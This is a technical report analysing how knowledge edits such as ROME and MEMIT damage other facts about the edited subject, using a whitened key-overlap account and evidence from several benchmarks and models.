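Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, found still lower scores. They combined 1,683 edits from CounterFact and a similar set of false facts about well-known subjects. Their Relation Score is the share of prompts about the edited subject, but unrelated to the edit, on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. After an edit that makes the chemist Carl Bosch a citizen of Canada, a new birthplace might be a fair inference, but his gender should stay the same. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify test facts related to the edit, and removed them.

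Unedited GPT-J had a Relation Score of 79.7%, which fell to 11.9% after editing with ROME, 17.4% with MEMIT and 27.7% with PMET. The MEMIT figure is doubtful because its row in the table is identical to the one for Llama-3-8B on nearly every measure, including the average probabilities. Another table in the same paper gives 25.8% for MEMIT on GPT-J, which is probably correct. With either figure, all three editors lowered the score by well over half.

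After a ROME edit, GPT-J gave the inserted object an average probability of 48.4% on these prompts and the true answer 3.3%. Wang and colleagues illustrate the error with a model that gives the Eiffel Tower's colour as "New York".

Losing knowledge would not be enough to produce such scores. A model that knew nothing about the Eiffel Tower should still prefer a colour to a city after "The color of Eiffel Tower is", because the question calls for a colour. If the edit had only erased facts, the Relation Score should therefore have stayed at around 50% or higher. At 11.9%, the model must be actively favouring the new object on questions that do not ask for it. (Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to later tokens paying too much attention to the edited subject.)

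The problem also occurs with true facts. Wang and colleagues repeated the ROME test on 2,532 records from zsRE and a set of recent Wikipedia facts, where the Relation Score fell from 68.2% to 18.8%.

### Why the two tests give different levels

After ROME edits, GPT-J scores 48.5% on R-Specificity and 11.9% on the Relation Score. The edits were probably very similar, because both groups kept the standard settings and got nearly the same results on reworded prompts (99.0% and 99.6%) and other subjects (79.4% and 80.3%). Most of the gap therefore has to come from the tests' questions and scoring.

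R-Specificity's reference answer is the model's first choice before the edit, which by definition starts ahead of every other token. The Relation Score uses the true answer, to which unedited GPT-J gave an average probability of only 8.8%. Suppose an edit raises the probability of "New York" to 20% on an unrelated prompt. "New York" would overtake a true answer at 9% but not a first choice at 40%, so the same edit would fail on the Relation Score and pass on R-Specificity.

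The starting scores also differ, because the unedited GPT-J ranked the wrong object above the correct one on about a fifth of Wang and colleagues' prompts, while R-Specificity includes no such cases. This explains only part of the gap, since ROME preserved about 15% of the original Relation Score and 48.5% of the original R-Specificity.

The choice of facts probably matters too. One group wrote a few prompts for each broad type of subject, while the other drew on a database with many relations. Neither group published a run that uses both kinds of reference answer on the same prompts, which would show how much each difference contributes.

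The names of the tests can also be confusing because papers use them differently. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024), for example, uses "Subject Specificity" for questions that keep the subject and change the relation, and "Relation Specificity" for questions that keep the relation and change the subject. *Relation Also Knows* and this report use the names the other way around.

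### Newer models and stricter scoring

Wang and colleagues also tested single edits on newer and larger models. On Llama-3-8B, the Relation Score fell from 92.7% to 29.4% after ROME, 17.4% after MEMIT and 19.8% after PMET. On Llama-2 13B, it fell from 94.9% to 34.9% after ROME, 15.9% after MEMIT and 43.2% after PMET. On GPT-NeoX, the largest model at 20 billion parameters, it fell from 83.8% to 15.1% after ROME, so larger models were not obviously less affected.

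*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller losses. Its benchmark, FINE-KED, pairs each of 3,085 edits with one other fact about the same subject. For example, one edit changes the father of the American politician Mitch McConnell to Muhammad al-Jawad, and the test asks for McConnell's country of citizenship. The model passes if it ranks the correct answer above every other possible answer. Unedited Llama-3-8B scored 80.9%. ROME lowered this to 53.0%, MEMIT to 61.5% and AlphaEdit to 65.6%, which are losses of roughly a fifth to a third of the original score. GPT-J lost more under ROME, falling from 87.6% to 50.3%.

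These losses are smaller even though the scoring is stricter. An answer that ranks first is also ahead of the inserted object, so Llama-3 would have scored at least 53.0% after ROME under Wang and colleagues' two-answer comparison, where they measured 29.4%. The difference must come from the facts, the prompts or the edits. One likely reason is that FINE-KED's facts were more strongly encoded in the models. Unedited Llama-3 ranked the correct answer first for about four in five of them, but gave Wang and colleagues' true answers an average probability of only 27%.

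Zhang and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely the tested relation resembled the edited one. ROME's score on Llama-3 was 47.8% for the most similar relations and 56.8% for the least similar, compared with about 81% for both before editing. So even facts with little connection to the edit, such as the name of an award, were at considerable risk. The most similar relations did not score lower with every editor and model. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored highest on them.

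Results on the *UniEdit* benchmark (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) look very different. Chen and colleagues checked whether edited models kept their earlier answers to questions that the edit should not affect. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1% after ROME and 98.7% after AlphaEdit. However, only some of these questions concern the edited subject. Each was built from the edited subject, the relation, the object or an unrelated entity, chosen at random, often with further steps added.

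That mixture can hide only a limited amount of damage. If a quarter of the questions started from the edited subject and accounted for every change after ROME, the model would still have kept about 80% of its answers to them, far more than in the other studies. But the edits were also much weaker. Only 75.8% of ROME's edits succeeded, and the model did no better on questions that required it to use the new fact (51.4%) than before editing (51.8%). An edit that hardly affects answers to differently worded questions about its own fact is less likely to disturb the subject's other facts.

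After many edits, the losses can be severe even with AlphaEdit. *HoReN* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit scored between 17% and 27% on WikiBigEdit after 500 to 3,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B. This benchmark's specificity questions share subjects and relations with the edits. Like other scores taken after many edits, these can't be compared directly with the single-edit results.

### The contrast with other subjects

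Several of these studies also ran the ordinary neighbourhood test. The table compares the loss on neighbourhood facts with the loss on other facts about the same subject, for single edits. In Zhang and colleagues' rows, the neighbourhood scores come from CounterFact and the same-subject scores from FINE-KED, so the edits differ. In the other rows, both scores come from the same experiments.

| Model | Editor | Study | Other subjects, before → after | Same subject, before → after |
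|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 78.6% → 76.0% | 100% → 41.1% |
| GPT-J | ROME | Liu, Liu and colleagues | 83.7% → 79.4% | 100% → 48.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | Wang and colleagues | 82.4% → 80.3% | 79.7% → 11.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | ROME | Wang and colleagues | 83.5% → 82.3% | 94.9% → 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | Wang and colleagues | 87.2% → 82.2% | 92.7% → 29.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | Wang and colleagues | 87.2% → 82.5% | 92.7% → 17.4% |
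| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME | Wang and colleagues | 80.6% → 72.7% | 83.8% → 15.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | Zhang and colleagues | 85.9% → 77.3% | 80.9% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | Zhang and colleagues | 85.9% → 78.5% | 80.9% → 65.6% |

Wang and colleagues' rows give the cleanest comparison, because both scores come from the same edits and both measure whether the true answer is still more likely than the inserted one. On Llama-3-8B, a ROME edit lowered the score by 5 points on questions about other subjects and by 63 points on unrelated questions about the edited subject. The questions about other subjects share the edited relation, so the inserted object is the right type of answer for them. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, "New York" is a possible location for the Louvre but not a possible colour for the Eiffel Tower, yet the edited models make the second kind of mistake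 far more often.

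## Which facts should an edit disturb if the layer is a linear memory?

A ROME edit adds multiples of a single vector, the residual δ, to the output of the edited layer. The editing formula gives the size of each multiple, so anyone with the model's keys can predict which facts an edit should disturb. Other facts about the edited subject should receive almost all of δ. A fact about another subject should receive a share that depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited key. The model's answer should change only if that share is large enough to make another answer more probable than the old one.

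### How much of the edit reaches another key

Let k be the key that enters the edited matrix at some token of some prompt. The layer returned Wk before the edit and returns Ŵk afterwards. Substituting ROME's update gives the difference:

Ŵk − Wk = p(k*, k) δ, with p(k*, k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The coefficient p is the whitened overlap between the two keys. It equals 1 for the edited key, which receives exactly δ, and a key with p = 0.2 receives a fifth of δ. The result is exact for a single edit, even if training never made W a least-squares memory, because it depends only on the update. The edit also does not change the keys, because it leaves everything below the matrix unchanged.

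Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this expression in *Knowledge in Superposition* and called the unwanted change an interference term. They studied long series of edits, which change the layer's output for a key k by p(k₁, k)δ₁ + p(k₂, k)δ₂ and so on, and argued that editing can be lossless only if all these coefficients are zero. This condition keeps the layer's output unchanged, but it is stricter than necessary for keeping the model's answers, since a small change in the output may not change the top answer.

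### Whitening

A change of coordinates turns p into an ordinary dot product. Multiply every key by C^(−1/2), the inverse of the matrix square root of C, and write k̃ for the result. Then

p(k*, k) = k̃*ᵀk̃ / ‖k̃*‖² = cos θ · ‖k̃‖ / ‖k̃*‖

where θ is the angle between the two transformed keys. Statisticians call the transformation whitening. Before it, ordinary keys are large in some directions and small in others. After it, they have the same mean square in every direction, and no two directions are correlated. Whitening shrinks the directions that ordinary text uses heavily and stretches the ones that it rarely uses.

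The second form of the equation shows that p is a "fraction" only in a loose sense. It is negative when the angle between the whitened keys is more than 90 degrees, and the edit then subtracts some of δ from the layer's output. It can exceed 1 if k is much longer than k* after whitening.

Also, p is not symmetric, because it divides by the length of the edited key. For two keys a and b, p(a, b) / p(b, a) = ‖b̃‖² / ‖ã‖², so an edit to the subject with the shorter whitened key spreads more to the other subject than the reverse edit does. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, Hu and colleagues measured 0.98 from Vladimir Mayakovsky to Vladimir Bukovsky and 0.87 in the other direction.

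ROME computes C by averaging kkᵀ without subtracting the mean key, so a component that all keys share also counts as a common direction. The keys of two unrelated names can have a high raw cosine just because both contain that component, and whitening removes most of its influence.

### A worked example

Suppose that keys have only two entries and C = diag(4, 1), so the first entry is typically twice as large as the second in ordinary text. The edited key is k* = (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 2, which gives p = (0.5k₁ + k₂) / 2 for any other key (k₁, k₂). Whitening halves the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. The table compares p with k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk*, the share each key would receive from an edit that ignored C.

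| Key k | Whitened key | Cosine with k* | Share without C | Share with C (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | (1, −2) | 0.32 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The key (2, 0) lies along the common direction, and C reduces its share from 0.8 to 0.5. The key (0, 1) lies along the rare direction, and C raises its share from 0.2 to 0.5. The key (2, −1) receives nothing, although its cosine with k* is 0.6, because whitening makes it orthogonal to k*. The last key receives a negative share despite a positive cosine. The example also shows the asymmetry, since editing (2, 1) sends half of the residual to (2, 0), but editing (2, 0) would send all of its residual to (2, 1).

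Of all the changes to W that send k* exactly to v*, ROME's has the smallest mean squared effect on ordinary keys. Here the mean of p² over ordinary text is 0.50, compared with 0.68 for the edit without C. C lowers this mean by reducing the edit's effect along common directions, but it increases the effect along directions that are rare in ordinary text. A rarely mentioned subject contributes almost nothing to the mean, so C does little to protect it if its key happens to lie near k*.

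The same calculation gives a rough scale for p. The mean of p² over ordinary text is 1 / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the average of kᵀC⁻¹k over ordinary keys is the number of entries in a key, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. If an edited subject's key had this average value, the typical size of p for a random token would be 1/80, or a little over 1%. This fits the finding that single edits rarely change answers about other subjects, but most tokens in ordinary text are not names, and a few subjects could have very large overlaps even with an average this small.

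Researchers often measure risk by the raw cosine between keys. *AnyEdit++* (2026), which inserts long passages as many linked edits, divides the change at each edited key into a signal from its own edit and crosstalk from the others. The crosstalk depends on products of the form kₜᵀAkⱼ, where A corresponds to C⁻¹. The paper treats a low cosine as equivalent to low crosstalk, assuming that A is well-conditioned, meaning that it does not stretch some directions far more than others. In the worked example, a ratio of only four to one was enough to make this equivalence fail, and the ratios in real language models are probably much larger.

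### Why the edit reaches every fact about the subject

The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" are identical up to "Tower". Each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so both prompts produce the same key at "Tower" in every layer. An edit to the tower's location therefore adds the same vector to the layer's output at that token in both prompts. Hu and colleagues obtained a p of 1.00 for the University of Washington with the wordings "is based in" and "is located in" in all four models for which they listed individual pairs.

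Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, generally lack this property because each token can also draw on the words after it, so a subject's key could vary with the relation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same whitened formula to these models, but averages the key over versions of the text with different parts hidden.

In an ordinary model, the key depends on the words before the subject. In "The designer of the Eiffel Tower was", the relation comes before the subject, so the key at "Tower" may partly reflect it. ROME partly allows for this by computing k* as an average over random prefixes. This average may not match the key in any single context, but because p is linear in k, p averages exactly 1 over those prefixes. The edit therefore adds slightly more than the full residual in some contexts and slightly less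 in others.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by replacing the averaged key with the key from the bare prompt throughout ROME's formula. On GPT-2 XL, the share of reworded prompts on which the edit worked fell from 95.8% to 88.7%, while the neighbourhood score hardly changed. Averaging seems to make the edit work in more contexts while barely changing its effect on other subjects.

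Papers describe the average differently, and the difference could matter here. In Meng and colleagues' formula, only the random prefix comes before the subject's name. Gupta and colleagues, and Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, instead describe keys taken from a prefix followed by the whole edit prompt. If the edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the second version lets the words "The mother tongue of" influence k*. Prompts about her other attributes might then have a p somewhat below 1.

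How far below has to be measured, and a high cosine with the edited key does not determine it. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, compared the keys that one subject produces in statements, questions and instructions. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average cosines were between 0.88 and 0.92. The key (2, 0) in the worked example has a cosine in the same range, 0.89, with the edited key, but receives only half of the residual.

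Liu, Si and colleagues also inserted facts about the same subject together and measured how much the edit's contribution to the layer's output changed when the prompt took another form. The average change was 26.1, but only 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix. They attribute the difference to C⁻¹, which magnifies small differences between keys in rare directions. Their proof is flawed because it assumes that the difference between the two keys is perpendicular to the edited key after whitening, which would give both keys the same p and leave the contribution unchanged. Magnifying a rare direction matters only if that direction affects the overlap with k*. The measurement may still mean that C makes p vary more between phrasings, although replacing C also changes the edit's overall strength.

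One group of subjects provides a sharper test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, studied edits that wrecked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J when researchers used ROME's original code. In nearly all of them, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token of a text has a very different key in these models from the same token later on. For these subjects, the product of the detector (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ and the bare key averaged 0.04 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 for ordinary subjects, which suggests a p of well under 1%. (These numbers are on a different scale from the 6,400 above, probably because the code first rescales the detector to unit length, which does not affect the edit.)

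If p is that small, a correctly computed edit should have almost no effect when the subject comes first. Yang and colleagues found that such edits succeeded in only 5.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J, against more than 90% for ordinary subjects. When they put a random prefix before the prompt at test time, success rose to 100% in both models. The subject, fact and edited weights were unchanged, but the prefix moved the subject out of the first position, so the subject's key matched the one used in the edit.

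Less extreme contexts can also weaken an edit, but the cause is harder to identify. Park and colleagues put sentences about related subjects before the edit prompt. For example, after an edit that changed Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a question about the iPhone might come before the prompt about where he works. MEMIT edits succeeded 90.9% of the time with no added sentence and 72.7% when the added sentence contained an uncommon word connected with the old answer. A lower p could explain some of this drop. However, the model's attention to words such as "iPhone" was also strong, and that attention can bring back the old answer without involving the subject's key.

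### When does the leak change an answer?

Suppose that the rest of the model reads the layer's output linearly, so that the score of each possible answer is a weighted sum of the output's entries. For another fact with the answer o, let the margin m be o's lead over the inserted object o* before the edit. Let the push b be the amount by which adding the whole of δ would raise the score of o* relative to o. The edit adds only p·δ, so the lead after the edit is m − p·b. The inserted object overtakes the old answer if

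p(k*, k) · b > m

With a push of 10 and a margin of 3, the answer changes when p is above 0.3. At p = 0.2, the old answer keeps a lead of 1, so it would still pass the neighbourhood test despite losing two-thirds of its margin. This may be why ROME reduced GPT-J's average margin on neighbouring subjects proportionally more than its pass rate. The same condition applies to any third answer, with its own push and margin, so an edit towards Rome could also make "Vatican" overtake "Paris".

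For other facts about the edited subject, p is about 1, so the answer changes whenever the push exceeds the margin. But the push may differ between relations, because later layers extract different information from the subject's vector for a prompt about its colour than for one about its location. The formula for p explains why the edit reaches the colour question, but not why the model would answer "New York", which requires later layers to extract the new location even when the prompt is about colour. For other subjects with the same relation, later layers do extract the kind of information that the edit inserted, so the push may be close to full strength, but p is usually small. If the difference in p outweighs the difference in push, that would explain why the edit damages facts about the edited subject much more than facts about other subjects.

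The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Liu, Si and colleagues added random noise to the values that ROME-style editing had found for single facts. The model usually still gave the new answer with noise of a length up to about 93, on average. A random direction seldom favours any particular competing answer, whereas the editor chose δ to favour o*.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derived a similar condition for ordinary fine-tuning. In their memory model, one small training step on a new fact changes the scores for another subject by the overlap between the two subjects' keys, multiplied by a factor that depends on the answers. Teaching a model that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan from Italy towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two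 cities' keys. Fine-tuning does not use C⁻¹, so the overlap is the raw dot product.

Kaplan and colleagues also consider many new facts at once. If the pushes are roughly independent, they partly cancel, and their combined size grows with the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. The chance of losing an old fact rises with that combined size and falls with the fact's margin. They present the model as qualitative, so it should predict which facts are more at risk but not the exact rates.

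By the same reasoning, small leaks from many ROME edits could add up. With a typical p of 1/80 and residuals of equal length in unrelated directions, 2,000 edits would add a vector about 0.56 times as long as one residual to an ordinary key's output. Most of that vector would be irrelevant to any given answer. The total would grow faster if many edits inserted the same object, because their residuals would tend to point the same way.

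### Where the linear account is only approximate

The change in the edited layer's output is exactly p·δ, but the layers above it rescale their inputs and pass them through attention and further nonlinear functions, so half of δ may not produce half of the push. The editor also optimised v* in prompts about the edited subject, and the same vector may have a different effect when added to another subject's representation. Researchers could measure the push directly by adding fractions of δ to another subject's output and recording the fraction at which the answer changes. The edit can also act at tokens other than the last one in a name, because the same matrix processes every token of the prompt and any of them can receive a share of δ.

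The key covariance C is an estimate. The formula still holds if p is computed with the same C that the editor used, but errors in the estimate affect how well C protects ordinary keys. ROME samples 100,000 keys, which is only about 16 for each of the 6,400 dimensions in GPT-2 XL. The estimate is least reliable in the rare directions, and C⁻¹ magnifies those directions, so edits made with two different samples of Wikipedia could spread to somewhat different subjects.

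Experiments with ROME's original code need a corrected formula. That code's mismatched denominator gave another key k a share of p(k*, k) / p(k*, k°) instead of p(k*, k), where k° is the key from the bare prompt. If p(k*, k°) is 0.8, every share is a quarter larger.

Methods that edit several layers have no single p. Even in one layer, a batch of MEMIT edits gives each key a mixture of many residuals. *DOW-KE* (2026) points out that, in both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the proportions of this mixture depend only on the keys and on statistics of the knowledge to preserve, so the new objects affect the residuals but not how they are mixed. AlphaEdit's shares also differ from p because it restricts the directions of the weight change. When an editor changes several layers, a leak in a lower layer alters other subjects' keys in the layers above, so adding up the shares from each layer gives only an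 approximation.

### What the account predicts

- When prompts ask for the edited relation of other subjects, answers should change more often as p rises. At the same p and push, those with the smallest margins should change first.
- Whitened overlap should predict the damage from ROME better than raw cosine does. The most informative subjects are those for which the two measures disagree.
- Having the same answer should not put a subject at risk unless its key also overlaps with the edited one. Tokyo Tower could be in more danger from an edit to the Eiffel Tower than the Louvre is, if its key overlaps more.
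- Damage can be one-sided. An edit to one subject may change an answer about another, while an equally strong edit to the second leaves the first alone.
- Subjects with a negative p should move away from the inserted object, which could even correct an answer if the unedited model wrongly preferred that object.
- At the last token of the edited subject's name, the layer's output should change by the same vector whatever relation comes afterwards. Changing the words before the name should alter the size of that change but not its direction.

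## How are the keys of different subjects arranged?

How far an edit spreads from one subject to another should depend on how much their keys overlap. Most pairs of subjects have keys that overlap very little, but a few have almost identical keys, at least in a model's first layer. In most of these few pairs, the names end the same way, which probably explains the overlap better than any similarity between the subjects themselves.

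### Overlaps among 128 subjects

Hu and colleagues measured the whitened overlap p, the share of an edit's residual that another key receives, in eleven models. These included GPT-J, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3.1 8B and three sizes of GPT-2. They drew 128 facts at random from those in CounterFact that every model completed correctly. They recorded the key at the last token of each subject in every layer and calculated p in both directions for every pair of subjects.

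This gives 16,256 overlaps per layer, excluding each key's overlap with itself. In every layer of every model, the overlaps averaged about zero and most were close to zero, but a few were very large (a heavy-tailed distribution). If the linear account is right, a typical edit should hardly affect most subjects but disturb a few of them badly.

A sample of 128 facts is too small to show how many subjects have a close neighbour. Hu and colleagues found that the shape of the distribution settled before they reached 128 facts, so their estimate of the typical overlap is probably reliable. But if a subject has only one close neighbour among CounterFact's 21,919 records, a random sample of 127 others would include that neighbour less than 1% of the time, so many subjects could have a near-duplicate key that the sample missed.

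Hu and colleagues also measured the angles between keys in the last layer of Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B. After whitening, the angles clustered around 90 degrees, which they took as a sign that the models tend to store facts at right angles to each other. But chance would produce a similar cluster, because a key in Llama-3 8B has 14,336 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions are typically within about half a degree of a right angle. The long tail of the distribution is more informative, because random directions would almost never produce it.

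Before whitening, the same keys did not tend to be at right angles to each other. In the layers that editors usually change, however, Liu, Si and colleagues found that the raw cosine between the keys of different subjects averaged only 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The choice of layer may explain the disagreement, since the first result comes from the last layer and theirs comes from layers in the first half of the model. The lower average in Qwen also fits the better neighbourhood scores of edited Qwen models, but an average gives little information about the few close pairs that are most at risk.

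### Does high kurtosis mean less superposition?

Hu and colleagues describe the overlaps as "knowledge superposition". In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Three neurons, for example, can represent three features at right angles, but not six. On this view, keys overlap because the model has too few dimensions to keep them all at right angles.

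Two keys can also overlap because their subjects have something in common, such as a nationality or the last syllable of a name. That kind of overlap could remain even in a model with plenty of room, so overlap alone doesn't prove a shortage of room.

To compare models and layers, Hu and colleagues used kurtosis, which for values x with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴

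A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Hu and colleagues treated higher kurtosis as a sign of weaker superposition and drew three conclusions from it:

- Larger models keep facts more separate, because kurtosis tended to rise with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families.
- Later layers have more superposition, because their kurtosis was lower.
- The Llama-2 architecture encourages superposition, because its kurtosis was lower than that of smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

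But kurtosis doesn't measure how large the overlaps are. Halving every overlap would leave it unchanged, because the standard deviation would halve too. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* points out that distributions with the same kurtosis can differ in variance, and that kurtosis is not strictly a measure of how peaked a distribution is. It is also very sensitive to extreme values, because it raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power. Suppose that all 16,256 overlaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Changing 14 of them to 1.00 would raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 930, even though the model would have more severe overlaps than before.

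If a few keys are nearly identical in the first layer but less similar in later layers, kurtosis will fall even if the typical overlap stays the same. The standard deviation of the overlaps in each layer, or the share of pairs above a threshold such as 0.2, would show more directly whether keys overlap more in later layers.

The evidence for the effect of model size is better. Hu and colleagues list the 20 largest overlaps in the first layer of four models. The twentieth largest is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.35 in GPT-2 Large, so the larger GPT-2 models have fewer strongly overlapping pairs in that layer.

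The comparison between architectures is harder to interpret. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while Llama runs them one after the other, and the two families split words into different tokens. Both differences can change what goes into a key.

### Why do some pairs overlap almost completely?

The table shows the pairs of differently named subjects with the largest overlaps in GPT-J's first layer, along with their overlaps in the first layer of the GPT-2 models. A range gives the values for the two directions.

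| Subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.87–0.98 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.94–0.95 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud, Pierre Trabaud | 0.90–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Windows 8.1, Mac OS X 10.1 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.71–0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.73–0.74 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.83–0.90 | 1.00 |
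| Croatia, Independent State of Croatia | 0.92–0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Afghanistan, Kingdom of Afghanistan | 0.85–0.86 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that these pairs overlap because the facts are closely related. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky were both native speakers of Russian, and Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 are both operating systems. But the names in each pair also end alike, and Hu and colleagues took each key from the last token of the name. Both operating systems end in the token "1", because GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokeniser, which separates digits from punctuation. Hu and colleagues do not list the tokens, but Mayakovsky and Bukovsky probably share a final token such as "ovsky", and Rambaud and Trabaud one such as "aud".

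In GPT-J's first layer, a shared last token is enough to produce an overlap of exactly 1. Attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the MLP's input does not yet include anything that attention has brought in from earlier words. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the key is

k = σ(W_in γ(h⁽⁰⁾))

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the vector for the token itself, γ normalises it, W_in is the first matrix of the MLP and σ is the nonlinear function. Some models add a vector for the token's position to h⁽⁰⁾, but GPT-J doesn't. It uses rotary position embeddings, as *Sabiá* (2023) notes in describing a Portuguese model trained from GPT-J, and these act only inside attention. The key therefore depends on the last token and nothing else.

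The shared-ending explanation is an inference, but it fits GPT-J's list well. Fourteen overlaps are 1.00. They come from the six pairs in the table, counted in both directions, and from the University of Washington, which appears twice in the sample. The next largest is 0.13. If p reflected how closely related two subjects are, we would expect some values between 0.13 and 1.00.

Some closely related subjects also have very little overlap in GPT-J. The value from Internet Explorer 5 to Microsoft Internet Explorer 6 is 0.94 in GPT-2 Medium, but the pair is not in GPT-J's top 20, so its value there is at most about 0.07. These two names end in different digits. The overlap of 0.13 is between Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, a sports car. Both names end in "2000", but the tokeniser uses a different token when a space comes first, which would explain why the overlap isn't 1.00.

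Meng and colleagues' equations show that in GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP and the input includes a position vector. Earlier words and the name's position can therefore affect the key even in the first layer. That would explain why names with the same ending usually have overlaps somewhat below 1 in the GPT-2 models.

Hu and colleagues predict that a first-layer edit changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. They did not make this edit to test the prediction. Their editing experiment applied a long series of ROME edits to GPT-J and recorded how the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined. If the shared-ending explanation is right, first-layer edits would affect much more text than they suggest. For example, editing Windows 8.1 in GPT-J's first layer would add the full residual wherever the token "1" appears, including in a football score.

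### Keys in the layers that editors change

These extreme pairs are weak evidence about ordinary edits, because ROME and MEMIT change layers after the first. By then, attention has had several layers to bring information about the rest of the name into the last token's hidden state, so a "Windows" name and a "Mac OS X" name can produce different keys even though both end in "1". Hu and colleagues also measured overlaps in these later layers, but they list individual pairs only for the first layer.

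Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured whitened overlaps in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, a layer that researchers edit. They took 100 facts from CounterFact and either rephrased the subject's name or shuffled its tokens. Both changes generally reduced the overlap with the original key from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Two names for the same thing can therefore have quite different keys, even when they end in the same word. In one example, an edit that placed Slovenia in Antarctica often failed on prompts that used the name "Republic of Slovenia".

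Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was at the word "Kobe" in a passage about basketball. For the BMW Z3 it was "Toyota Celica", and for the American football player Emmitt Smith it was a list of baseball players ending in "Tom Glavine". None of these matches shares an ending with the subject, so in this layer the key evidently also depends on the kind of thing a name refers to.

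These scores are hard to compare with p because Yan and colleagues did not divide them by the subject's overlap with itself. The match between Jordan and Kobe scored 3,899. Keys in Llama-2-7B have 11,008 entries, so if Jordan's key had the average length after whitening, p would be about 0.35. The same assumption gives 0.77 for Emmitt Smith and Tom Glavine. Names may have longer keys than average, which would make both figures too high. These were also the best matches in a very large search, so most pairs of athletes probably overlap much less.

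Similar product names can also have similar keys in these layers. Liu, Si and colleagues found a raw cosine of around 0.5 between the keys of "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" in Qwen2.5-7B, although the names end in different digits. When they edited the model to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the edited model also connected the iPhone 11's release with Musk. This happened whether the editing formula used C or the identity matrix. A single example isn't enough to show that the similar keys caused the edit to spread.

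In the edited layers, keys at the ends of names may also share a component that is uncommon in ordinary text. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes another locate-then-edit method, maps how much edits to Llama 3 change the hidden states of each token in a news paragraph. The changes were generally larger at the last tokens of names, such as "ner" in "Donner", than at other tokens. A shared component is one possible explanation. If it is correct, an average over all tokens would underestimate the typical overlap between two subjects.

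It is less clear how much the last token itself still matters. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to identify a token from its hidden state at each layer. The classifiers were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around the middle of the model. Editors often change layers before the midpoint, such as layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28, so the last token could still influence the keys there considerably. However, the classifiers used hidden states, not the keys inside the MLP.

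Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether similar wording makes a prompt more vulnerable to AlphaEdit edits. They asked about other subjects either in the words of the edit prompt or in very different words. The model's top answer changed on 56.6% of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3% of the others. This suggests wording matters somewhat, but the experiment varied the sentence around the subject, not the ending of the subject's name.

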